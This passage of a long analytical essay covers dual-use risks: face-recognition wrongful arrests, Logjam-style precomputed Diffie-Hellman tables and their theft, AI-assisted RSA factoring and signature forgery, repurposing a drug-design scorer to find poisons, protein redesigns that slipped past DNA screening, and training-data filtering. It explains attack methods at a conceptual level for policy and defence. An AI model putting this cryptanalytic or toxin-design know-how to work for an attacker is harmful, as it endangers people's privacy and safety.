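The test with the legislators could not have revealed this problem, because every one of them was in the database. Suppose police search for 100 suspects, 60 of whom are in the database, and the software puts the right person first for all 60. The other 40 searches will usually also produce a first result, which will be an innocent person who looks like the suspect. A detective who arrested whoever came first would arrest up to 40 innocent people, using software with a perfect test score. Comparing the two pictures by eye is a weak check, since the software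 picked the candidate for the resemblance. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the person was that day, is a much better check.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, had that kind of evidence, but the police did not look for it. They arrested her in July 2025 for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she was held until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee. Part of the delay came from alleged probation violations in an older case. She lost her home and car, and is suing for $10 million.

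In Lipps's case, police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search on the photograph from a fake identity card that the thief had used. They passed her name to Fargo police as a possible suspect. West Fargo police told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that they use Clearview. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that Fargo's chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance pictures. Lipps's lawyers say the woman in those pictures had a different build, different features and different tattoos. Zibolski learned only in March 2026, almost three months after Lipps's release, that the lead had come from West Fargo's software and not from a state database. He apologised, having defended the investigation the week before, according to MPR News'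 *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail because of a false match in Louisiana. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The detective who asked for the warrant had written only that "a credible source" had named Reid. A *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database links the case to Clearview through public records, which showed that the sheriff's office had a contract with one face recognition company and paid it $25,000 a year.

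CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition software of all makes. The true number is probably higher, because a defendant whose warrant mentions only a credible source may never learn that the software identified him.

### What police have gained

The strongest argument for the software is its use in crimes where the police have only a face. In October 2026 investigators in Livonia, Michigan, posed online as a 15-year-old boy and then used Clearview, among other tools, to identify a school maintenance worker who had arranged to meet the boy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). These are allegations in an affidavit, and the investigator also traced the man's phone number, so Clearview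 may not have been essential. The same month an operation on Long Island located 34 missing children and teenagers, according to Clearview AI's press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026). That figure covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many the police would have found without Clearview.

A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, told BuzzFeed News that Clearview had helped him identify one man suspected of cashing fake cheques. The Evansville chief called Clearview a very useful source of leads in the same statement that announced his officer's resignation. Clearview's own success stories warrant more caution. It took credit in its advertising for a terrorism arrest in New York, but according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*, the police did not use its identification.

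Half a million searches probably solved some crimes, and some of the crimes under investigation are terrible. But to estimate the uplift, we would need to know how many searches police forces ran, how many gave a correct name, and how many of those people the police would have found without the software. Police forces could collect these figures but mostly don't publish them.

### Limiting customers or limiting searches

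The settlement limits who may be a customer. It would have kept the app from Catsimatidis, Macy's and the investors, but it did not stop the Evansville officer or prevent the arrest of Lipps, and it leaves the border agency free to buy. Most of the documented harm involves customers the settlement still allows. That may partly be because government bodies must answer records requests and lawsuits, while a shop that wrongly bans someone as a thief can keep quiet about it. The lack of known victims of the 200 companies' use of the app is weak evidence that there were none.

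Restricting who can subscribe also doesn't always stop others from getting search results. Smalley notes in *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons* that police whose departments have banned Clearview sometimes ask other forces to run searches for them. Fargo police had no Clearview subscription of their own but still arrested a woman based on a Clearview search.

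In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues for the strictest limit on customers. The article's publisher, the campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation, holds that police should not have face recognition even if it is fully accurate. Greater accuracy would not have helped in Evansville, where a better match would only have served the officer better. But a ban would also end the searches for missing children, and we don't have the figures to judge how much harm that would do.

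Limiting searches addresses the known harms more directly, but some limits are weak. Requiring a case number doesn't stop anyone who knows one. Customs and Border Protection's contract requires monthly reports with each user's name and total searches, which would expose someone who searched as often as the Evansville officer but not someone who made two personal searches. Requiring a second person to approve each search beforehand is a much better check than requiring a case number. After the Lipps case, Fargo restricted face searches to its criminal investigators, required a commander to approve and track each one, and banned the use of other departments' software, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

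Fargo's new rules don't require any evidence besides the match before an arrest, though that requirement would have helped Lipps most. Another useful rule would require detectives to tell the judge when a lead came from face recognition, so the judge could ask what other evidence they had. Limiting searches with rules like these would probably prevent more harm than any further narrowing of the customer list short of a ban. But when a company gives free trials to individual officers, their commanders can't enforce the rules because they don't know there is anything to check.

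## Precomputed tables for breaking encryption: who can build them and who can steal them

Clearview can close a customer's account because every search runs on Clearview's computers. Nobody has that kind of control over a table of numbers for reading encrypted internet traffic, because the table works for anyone who has a copy. In 2015, probably only a government could have built the most valuable of these tables, but a thief could have carried one away in a backpack.

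### How Diffie-Hellman works and how to attack it

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. They then use that number to encrypt their messages. Websites, VPNs (private connections across the public internet) and SSH (the standard way to log in to a remote server) have all relied on this method.

An example with small numbers shows how it works. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime, 23, and a base, 5. They divide every result by 23 and keep only the remainder. Alice secretly picks 6, computes 5^6, which leaves 8, and sends Bob the 8. Bob secretly picks 10, computes 5^10, which leaves 9, and sends Alice the 9. Alice raises 9 to the power 6 and gets 3. Bob raises 8 to the power 10 and also gets 3, because both have computed 5^60. The eavesdropper, Eve, has seen 23, 5, 8 and 9, but not 3.

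Eve can work out the 3 if she finds either secret exponent. Finding the 6 that produced the 8 is called taking a *discrete logarithm*. With a prime as small as 23 she can try every exponent, but no computer could do that for a 512-bit prime, which has about 154 digits.

A better method relies on logarithms turning multiplication into addition. Eve starts with the logarithms of a few small primes. Since 5^2 is 25, which leaves 2, the logarithm of 2 is 2. To get the logarithm of 3, she uses 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, which leaves 1, whose logarithm is 0. Powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so 2 + 2 + 2 + log 3 must be a multiple of 22, and log 3 is 16. These two logarithms are her table. When she intercepts Alice's 8, she splits it into 2 × 2 × 2 and adds 2 + 2 + 2 to get 6, Alice's secret. Bob's 9 is 3 × 3, so his secret is 16 + 16 = 32, or 10 after subtracting 22.

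Eve could have built that table before Alice and Bob sent anything, and it works against everyone else who uses 23 and 5.

The *number field sieve*, the fastest known method for large primes, is a far more elaborate version of the same idea. The attacker first chooses a polynomial, which sets up a second number system to work in. The attacker then searches for millions of relations like 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, a stage called sieving, and solves them together with linear algebra to produce the table. These three stages depend only on the prime and make up nearly all the work. Only the last stage, descent, uses an intercepted number, which the attacker breaks into pieces whose logarithms are in the table.

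### One week for the table, 70 seconds for each key

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes carrying out this attack on two 512-bit primes that real websites were using. The fourteen researchers gave the details again, with new cost estimates, in a 2019 version. Each prime took 89,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), or about ten years on a single core. Choosing the polynomial took 7,600 of those core-hours, sieving took 21,400 and linear algebra took 60,000. The researchers ran the first two stages in idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 cores and had each table in about a week. A single server could then recover a key in a median of 70 seconds.

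They put the descent at about ten minutes of processor time, or 0.17 core-hours, so for an attacker who opens n connections,

core-hours per connection = 89,000 ÷ n + 0.17

One connection costs 89,000 core-hours. If a million connections share the prime, each costs about a quarter of an hour.

Many connections shared primes. A prime p is safest when (p − 1)/2 is also prime, as with 23 and 11. Such primes are slow to find, so developers often built a standard one into their software. Cryptographers knew that an attacker could reuse most of the computation across connections that share a prime, but according to Adrian and colleagues, the people building real systems seem to have overlooked this.

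The 512-bit primes were left over from American export rules of the 1990s, which had forced companies to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. In early 2015, 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular domains still accepted these short primes, and 92% of those sites used one of the same two primes. Modern browsers no longer requested the weak encryption, but the researchers found a flaw, which they named Logjam, that let an attacker between browser and server change the browser's request to ask for it. The server signed the prime it sent back but not the type of encryption it had chosen, so the browser could not tell that the attacker had changed its request.

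### The estimate for 1024-bit primes

Most servers used longer primes, usually of 1024 bits. Nobody has publicly built a table for one, so the cost is an extrapolation.

| Length of prime | Building the table | Opening one connection with it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits | about 4,900 core-years | 43 core-hours |
| 1024 bits (estimate) | about 6 million core-years | 30 core-days |

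The estimated work for the 1024-bit table has fallen from 45 million core-years to about 6 million. The team gave the higher figure, which Chiodo quotes, in 2015, and thought that hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars could finish the table in a year. They had also predicted about 37,000 core-years for 768 bits, but when another group did that computation in 2016, it took about 4,900. Multiplying that by 1,220, the ratio between 1024 and 768 bits in the standard formula for the sieve's running time, gives the new estimate. The team also lowered their estimate of the hardware cost to about $13 million, assuming somebody designed special chips for the job. They warn that estimates from this formula are often wrong by a factor of ten.

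The researchers scanned the internet in early 2015 to find out what such a table would decrypt. The percentages below are the shares of servers whose ordinary connections an eavesdropper with the table could have read just by listening.

| Type of server | Best single 1024-bit table | Ten tables |
|---|---|---|
| Popular encrypted websites | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| VPN servers, older protocol (IKEv1) | 66.1% | 66.1% |
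| VPN servers, newer protocol (IKEv2) | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH servers | 25.7% | 25.7% |

The best prime for attacking websites differed from the best one for VPNs and SSH, so an attacker who wanted all three would have needed two tables. Eight more tables would have added only a few websites. The figures count servers rather than conversations, so a bank's busy website counts the same as a hobbyist's blog.

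### Whether the NSA built one

The researchers suggested that the US National Security Agency had already done this, though no published document confirms it. They inferred it from classified papers that Edward Snowden leaked and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published. These describe a system that decrypts VPN traffic from recordings alone. The system sends both sides of the opening exchange, plus any pre-shared password, to high-performance computers that return the key. An attack on Diffie-Hellman would need the same inputs. The system also seems to work on many VPNs without anyone first breaking into a particular machine.

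The agency could certainly have afforded to build the tables. The 2012 budget for American codebreaking was $10.5 billion, and the 2013 request included increases of more than $100 million for each of two codebreaking programmes. Those increases are weak evidence that it built them, since an agency that size has many other uses for computers.

Other explanations are possible. The leaked papers also mention malicious software on routers, although the researchers note that it works without the opening exchange and so looks like a separate method. A flaw in how some VPN products chose their secret numbers would require the same recordings as a table, but it probably would not work across so many products. The researchers call the leaks only ["consistent with"](Adrian and colleagues) a break that uses a precomputed table.

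 At the 2019 price, though, it would be surprising if the agency had never tried.

The NSA also advises Americans on protecting their traffic, and it had recommended moving to a newer, elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman, which has no known shortcut of this kind. The researchers complained on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2015) that people tend to ignore such advice when it comes without reasons, especially from an agency that appears to have tried to plant weaknesses in encryption standards. If the NSA had the table, it could hardly have explained its advice without revealing what it could do.

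### Who could use a stolen table

A rival power that could afford to build its own table would save some money and perhaps a year by stealing one. A criminal gang has effectively no chance of opening even one connection without the table. Stealing it would cut the computing needed to open a first connection from 6 million core-years to 30 core-days, a factor of about 70 million. With the table and suitable software, one 36-core server could open a connection in about 20 hours, or a little over 400 a year.

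The thief also needs traffic to decrypt. A gang might record what passes over a café's wireless network, or bribe somebody at an internet provider, but it cannot tap undersea cables. For many VPNs, it would also need the shared password. A government that controls its country's telephone company but has no major codebreaking agency may therefore have the most to gain from stealing the tables.

Chiodo estimates that the table for a 1024-bit prime would take up a little over 6 terabytes, so a thief could carry it on a couple of portable drives. He gets this figure by multiplying the size of the table for a 512-bit prime, about 2.5 gigabytes as text, by 2,500.

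This estimate is very rough because 2,500 is the ratio between the numbers of rows in the two systems of equations that the builder has to solve, not between the sizes of the finished tables. The team's 2019 figures give a ratio of about 360, which would reduce the estimate to 0.9 terabytes. But the number of rows may be a poor guide to the table's size. The table lists logarithms for primes up to a certain limit, which the team put at 27 bits for the smaller table and 40 bits for the larger. There are about 5,400 times as many primes below the higher limit, and each logarithm is twice as long, so a complete table would take 2.5 × 5,400 × 2 = 27,000 gigabytes, or 27 terabytes. A more compact file format would at least halve that. One person could carry even the largest of these tables, so Chiodo's conclusion still holds.

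### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA has lost powerful tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published about a gigabyte of the agency's hacking software, including EternalBlue, which let an attacker remotely run programs on other people's Windows computers. According to Chiodo, the agency had known of the underlying weakness for more than five years without telling Microsoft, and knew how much damage the tool could do if it leaked.

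Hackers soon built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded about $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. It hit Renault, FedEx, the German railways and Russian government bodies, and some British hospitals had to turn patients away. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so most victims had not installed it. The hackers needed far less skill to use EternalBlue than the NSA had needed to create it.

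A 1024-bit table is much larger than a gigabyte, but thieves can take large amounts of data. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, allegedly took more than 50 terabytes of material home over the years, which Chiodo notes is close to his estimate for the size of ten tables. A court later sentenced Martin to nine years in prison. Chiodo also repeats an allegation that the Shadow Brokers' files came from Martin, but no court has established this.

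These cases show that a rich and secretive agency can lose both its best tools and huge amounts of data. We can't infer from them how often this happens, and the NSA may guard a table inside a computing centre better than software that its staff use every day. But the theft of a table would be much harder to notice, because somebody decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on anyone's computer, whereas WannaCry put a ransom demand on its victims' screens.

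Installing Microsoft's update protects a computer from EternalBlue, but switching a server to a new prime protects only its future conversations. A table for the old prime can still be used to decrypt any earlier conversations that someone recorded.

Makers can lose their monopoly even if nobody steals anything. American officials set the export limits of the 1990s so that only the NSA could break the encryption. Two decades later, academics broke it in a week with idle computers, and by 2017 newer software and hardware had cut this to two days. An assessor who relies on a tool being hard to make should also estimate how long it will stay hard to make.

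### Breaking RSA keys in bulk

RSA seems better protected against shared attacks. Each RSA key contains its own large number, the product of two secret primes, which an attacker has to factor. No two users should have the same number, so there is no common prime to build a table for. But an attacker can still reuse some of the searching across numbers of the same length. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, calculated that factoring a large batch of keys together would take far fewer computing resources per key than factoring them separately.

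In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a better way of doing this for 1024-bit keys. Its AI agents had worked with human cryptographers, as Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports. The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, for a Russian security news site. The shared preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, and each key after that costs about a thirtieth as much. If C is the cost of breaking a single key by the ordinary method,

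cost of n keys = C + n × C ÷ 30

A hundred keys would then cost 4.3C instead of 100C. The saving comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the algorithm.

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates C at about $30 million of rented computing. If both estimates hold, a hundred keys would cost $130 million instead of $3 billion. That would save a government with a list of targets a lot of money, but it would hardly help anyone who wants to break only one key.

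Stealing the preparation would also help a thief much less than stealing a Diffie-Hellman table. Breaking each further key would still cost about $1 million, whereas breaking a Diffie-Hellman connection would take 30 core-days. But a server may use the same RSA key for years, so breaking one key could be worth more than breaking one connection.

DeepMind's second result concerns forged signatures. In September 2026 another group forged an RSA-1024 signature without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. In *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, Ferreira (2026) described the attack as within reach of state actors. According to Antipov, two DeepMind agents repeated it in under four days with 391 core-years, mostly through better code and organisation. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and fixed the errors without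 human debugging. The attacker must first get the signing device to answer about 4 billion chosen requests, so the device's owner can block the attack by limiting requests. DeepMind tested the attack on a software imitation of such a device.

AI is also reducing the expertise an attacker needs. On 3 September 2026, a team at Cognition used the company's Devin coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, for roughly $400,000 of computing. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Anthropic's model Claude to factor the larger RSA-896, a 270-digit number, and published the two factors on his page *RSA-896* (2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle graphics processors. Both projects used the existing number field sieve, and the AI systems did the engineering. Attackers still need the computers,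 but they no longer need a team of specialists who have spent years tuning the software.

### What is still exposed

The 2015 percentages no longer describe the web. After the Logjam paper, the main browsers began rejecting short primes, and Chrome stopped supporting the older form of Diffie-Hellman. The researchers advised server owners to use primes of at least 2048 bits or move to elliptic curves. Publishing was easy to justify because these replacements already existed and the most likely attacker may have known about the weakness for years.

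The same reasoning supports DeepMind's decision to publish. The US standards agency, NIST, had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys. But it still allows people to check old ones, and a system that accepts old signatures might also accept a new forgery with an old date. Equipment that nobody has updated is also at risk from attackers who can pay for the computing.

According to the *Scenario-Based Evaluation*, 2048-bit RSA keys remain out of reach of these methods by a factor of around 100 billion. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have made other, unpublished discoveries. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) links these to the NSA's recent call for a faster move to new encryption. Upgrading won't protect traffic that somebody recorded when 1024-bit primes were standard, and some of that traffic will still be worth reading.

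## A drug-discovery model turned to finding poisons

Some dangerous products take far less computing to produce than a Diffie-Hellman table. A small drug company generated a list of about 40,000 possible poisons in under six hours on a 2015 Mac.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for medicines for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how somebody might misuse AI built for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company's scientists had spent decades on such software without considering that question. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, quotes their admission that "we were naive in thinking about the potential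 misuse of our trade".

To prepare the talk, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina set the company's molecule-designing software, MegaSyn, to look for toxicity and left it running overnight. Its list included known chemical weapons and new molecules that it rated as more toxic. The two men were uneasy about having gone even that far. They didn't narrow the list down, and they didn't make or test anything on it. They described the experiment with two colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and also briefed the White House's science office.

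### One sign in the formula

Software of this kind proposes molecules, scores each one and steers towards proposals that score well. A much simplified score for a drug candidate might be

score = predicted activity − w × predicted toxicity

where activity means the effect on the disease target and w is a positive number that sets how heavily toxicity counts. The company's change amounted to

score = predicted activity + w × predicted toxicity

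Here are three imaginary molecules, with invented figures and w = 1.

| Molecule | Predicted activity | Predicted toxicity | Score with a penalty | Score with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the penalty, A comes first and B last. Replacing the penalty with the reward puts B first by a wide margin, although the predictions are the same. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, likewise describes the redirection as little more than a change of sign.

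A filter that keeps poisons out of medicines has to recognise poisons. If it can pick the more toxic of two molecules nine times in ten, it can do so equally well for a user who wants to keep the toxic one. Every improvement that protects patients therefore also helps a poisoner, and the company could hardly make the filter worse on purpose.

For each quantity that a product predicts, asking who would want it high and who would want it low works better than listing the product's intended uses. A list for MegaSyn would have included finding medicines and avoiding side effects, neither of which suggests a weapon. The same question would have alerted the electricity company to burglars. It also applies to defensive tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) includes software that predicts biological risk in its table of hazards, because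 a user could use it to look for dangerous designs.

In his critical response, *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) calls the experiment "trivial genius" because anybody in the field knows that an algorithm that lowers toxicity can also raise it. He is probably right about the mathematics. But Ekins and Urbina knew the mathematics as well as anyone, and they didn't think about who might use it that way until an invitation from arms control experts prompted them to. A team that does this exercise alone is likely to miss things that an outsider would quickly ask about.

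### A predicted molecule is not a made one

Von Csefalvay's main objection is that a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon. No model could reliably judge whether a given molecule could be made at a reasonable cost. Many drug candidates that look good on a computer fail in the laboratory or in patients, and predicted poisons could fail in the same way. Weapons designers also need much more from a substance than toxicity. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was impossible in practice.

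A simple formula helps here. Let d be the chance that a user has a suitable design, and m the chance that the user can make and use the substance once the design is in hand. If a design tool raises d from d₀ to d₁,

uplift = (d₁ − d₀) × m

However good the tool is, the uplift can never exceed m. The figures below are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| User | d₀ | d₁ | m | Uplift |
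|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Organised group with some chemists | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| State weapons programme | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A ninetyfold rise in the amateur's chance of having a design hardly matters, because he can't make anything. The usual reply to von Csefalvay is that some users already have the laboratories, materials and trained people, and might lack only a design. The 2022 paper adds that a user can hire help. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers' warning that commercial chemical synthesis is "poorly regulated".

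Von Csefalvay answers that the users who have laboratories have also had design software for years. He also thinks hardly anybody needs a new poison, since the old ones are lethal enough. If the group in the table would settle for a weapon that already exists, its d₀ is close to 1 and its uplift almost disappears. This is the right baseline for most attackers, and the headlines of 2022 left it out, but it doesn't fit somebody who wants a substance that existing controls don't cover. Von Csefalvay concedes such a substance would interest an attacker, but says the models of the time didn't help with that. He may well have been right, though neither he nor the 2022 paper tested it.

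Chan and colleagues rank users similarly, using more recent evidence. Lone actors gain mostly information and help with problems, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but a small gain may matter more when a state has it. Insiders are a separate worry because they can get round checks that stop everyone else. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group.

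The value of m can also change. According to the review, controlled trials have found that practical laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier. But an industry body's briefing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), expects AI agents to run several biological tools together and link them to automated laboratories, which could make the tools accessible to more people.

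### What the experiment left unmeasured

The experiment measured how long the computer took, but it did not measure uplift, because nobody compared the company's results with what a chemist could have found in the same time without the software. The people who ran the experiment had also built the software, so what they did in an evening is weak evidence of how an outsider would have done. But Hendrix reports that they built it on open-source software and a public collection of molecules, so a competent outsider would not have had to start from nothing.

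Nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules are actually poisonous. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the predictions correlate with real toxicity. But a search that keeps only the highest scores also favors molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates, so the top-scoring new molecules are probably less toxic on average than their scores suggest. Nobody worked out how many of the molecules a chemist could make, either.

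The count of 40,000 is a poor measure of danger. Someone with one laboratory can't test that many candidates, and without a way to choose among them, a longer list may be no more useful than a short one.

### Keeping users away from the scoring formula

The company published its warning without the operational details. Because MegaSyn was a commercial product, the company could also decide who used it. The authors said they would restrict future models or put them behind an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a user send requests to software that stays on the maker's computers. This suits the problem well because a customer who can only ask for molecules cannot change the sign in the formula. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and could cap how many a user generated at once. The authors also suggested waiting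 lists, with checks of applicants' credentials, and a hotline for reporting anyone designing poisons.

Von Csefalvay thinks such rules would hinder honest chemists and barely slow a determined attacker, who can assemble similar software from public parts. If the rules applied only to MegaSyn, the burden seems small, since paying customers have to identify themselves anyway. His criticism is much stronger against a general rule for the field, where most users are academics and most of the tools are already public.

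### Redesigned proteins and the check on DNA orders

Biologists also buy much of their material to order. A researcher who wants a particular protein can order DNA that encodes it, and the supplier's software first compares the order with known dangerous sequences. This screening keeps m low for people who could not make the DNA themselves.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI tools for designing proteins could get a toxin past DNA suppliers' screening. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the idea to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source design software to produce altered versions of harmful proteins, then asked DNA suppliers to screen them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein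 design tools* (*Science*, 2 October 2025) that the existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team then developed and distributed software patches that greatly improved detection, especially of the versions most likely to still function.

Like the 2022 experiment, these studies were done on computers, so they don't show how many of the altered proteins would have harmed anyone. Their finding was nevertheless more urgent than the list of poisons, because the flaw weakened a barrier to making harmful proteins. The list concerned design, which was seldom an attacker's main difficulty.

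It also had an owner who could repair it. Horvitz's team worked in confidence for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after the patches were in wide use. Software security researchers have long practised this kind of responsible disclosure. To decide whom to tell early, the team asked who could already repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, of the screening software maker RTX BBN, said that "if someone is already in the room, there's no point" in putting up a door behind them. Telling such a person adds almost nothing to what they can do, so the team was in effect estimating uplift without putting a number on it.

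After the patches, the team still had to decide what to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, it consulted government agencies and biosecurity bodies. Some wanted everything made public so that people could check and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

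Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and an expert committee reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the files into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to working software. Successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has passed, and the arrangement sets out how to transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme going, and believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access of this kind.

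Using a third party is sensible because researchers have an interest in who gets to check their work. The committee can establish that an applicant is a real scientist with a plausible project. It has much less control over what happens to a file afterwards, and an insider with a real job and a bad purpose might well pass. The Evansville police officer who misused Clearview, for example, could easily have proved where he worked.

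The patches will also become outdated. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous is a significant challenge. *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues), co-written by several of the same researchers, argues that suppliers should screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Neither approach helps if a supplier doesn't screen at all. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan US legislation to make screening compulsory.

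### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Both the API and the committee depend on someone controlling access to the product. Makers of biological models often publish the *weights*, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a model on their own computers, and after that no one can control access. Some of these makers have tried to leave the dangerous ability out of their models before release.

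Some developers limit what a biological model can do by choosing its training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. As a result, both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses, but ESM3-open lost little performance on other tasks.

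Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method more carefully in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models at several sizes, one with viral data and one with it filtered out. One test was to predict how a mutation changes a protein, which bigger models generally do better. The filtered models kept 99% of the improvement that came with size on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13% to 60%).

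Filtering therefore worked as its designers hoped, and its effect grew with model size. But when the team trained the filtered models further on the withheld data, the models regained almost all of the lost performance at little cost. Larger models cost more to restore, so filtering might be more effective at much greater sizes, but at the sizes tested the cost would deter almost no one who had the skill and the data. Chan and colleagues, who review other attempts to filter data for biological models, also conclude that filtering alone is not enough.

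These tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. The team trained only one model of each kind, all with the same architecture. The cost of restoring the ability doesn't include finding and preparing the data. The team considers this omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public.

That last point suggests restricting the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level and carry no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when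 fast sharing saves lives.

The proposal concentrates on new data because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It also assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to become good at predicting it. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for this, since their models mostly failed to make up for missing data on one virus family by learning from other families. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive, and that the levels would need revising if models generalise well from such basic data.

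### Withholding, vetting and leaving out

Ekins and Urbina lost very little by withholding their results, since no honest chemist needs a list of 40,000 possible poisons. They probably didn't prevent much harm either, because a skilled attacker could produce another list. Withholding protects best when results are hard to reproduce, but those are also the results other scientists most need to see before trusting them.

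Other people did need the protein team's results. Someone who writes screening software has to know what the old version missed, in more detail than a summary gives. Vetting readers gives these people access, but it adds paperwork and delay, and it is somewhat unfair to good scientists whose employers the committee has never heard of. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) respond to this unfairness by recommending clear criteria that researchers in unusual circumstances can meet. They would also let more people use a risky tool through an API than download it, because an API lets the developer monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

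Leaving an ability out of the model requires no judgement about users' character, so it is the only one of the three that still has any effect after open release. But it takes the ability from everyone. A vaccine researcher who wants to know how a virus may change loses the same predictions as an attacker, and has to do the extra training or find another model. It would have made no sense for MegaSyn, which needed information about toxicity to keep poisons out of medicines, even though removing that information would have made the model harder to turn into a poison finder.

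Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that may ease this trade-off. Developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. The team also had to decide what to release, because a paper showing that a safeguard can be removed cheaply could help people remove it. It published the finding but withheld the models, the prepared data and the code for the further training.

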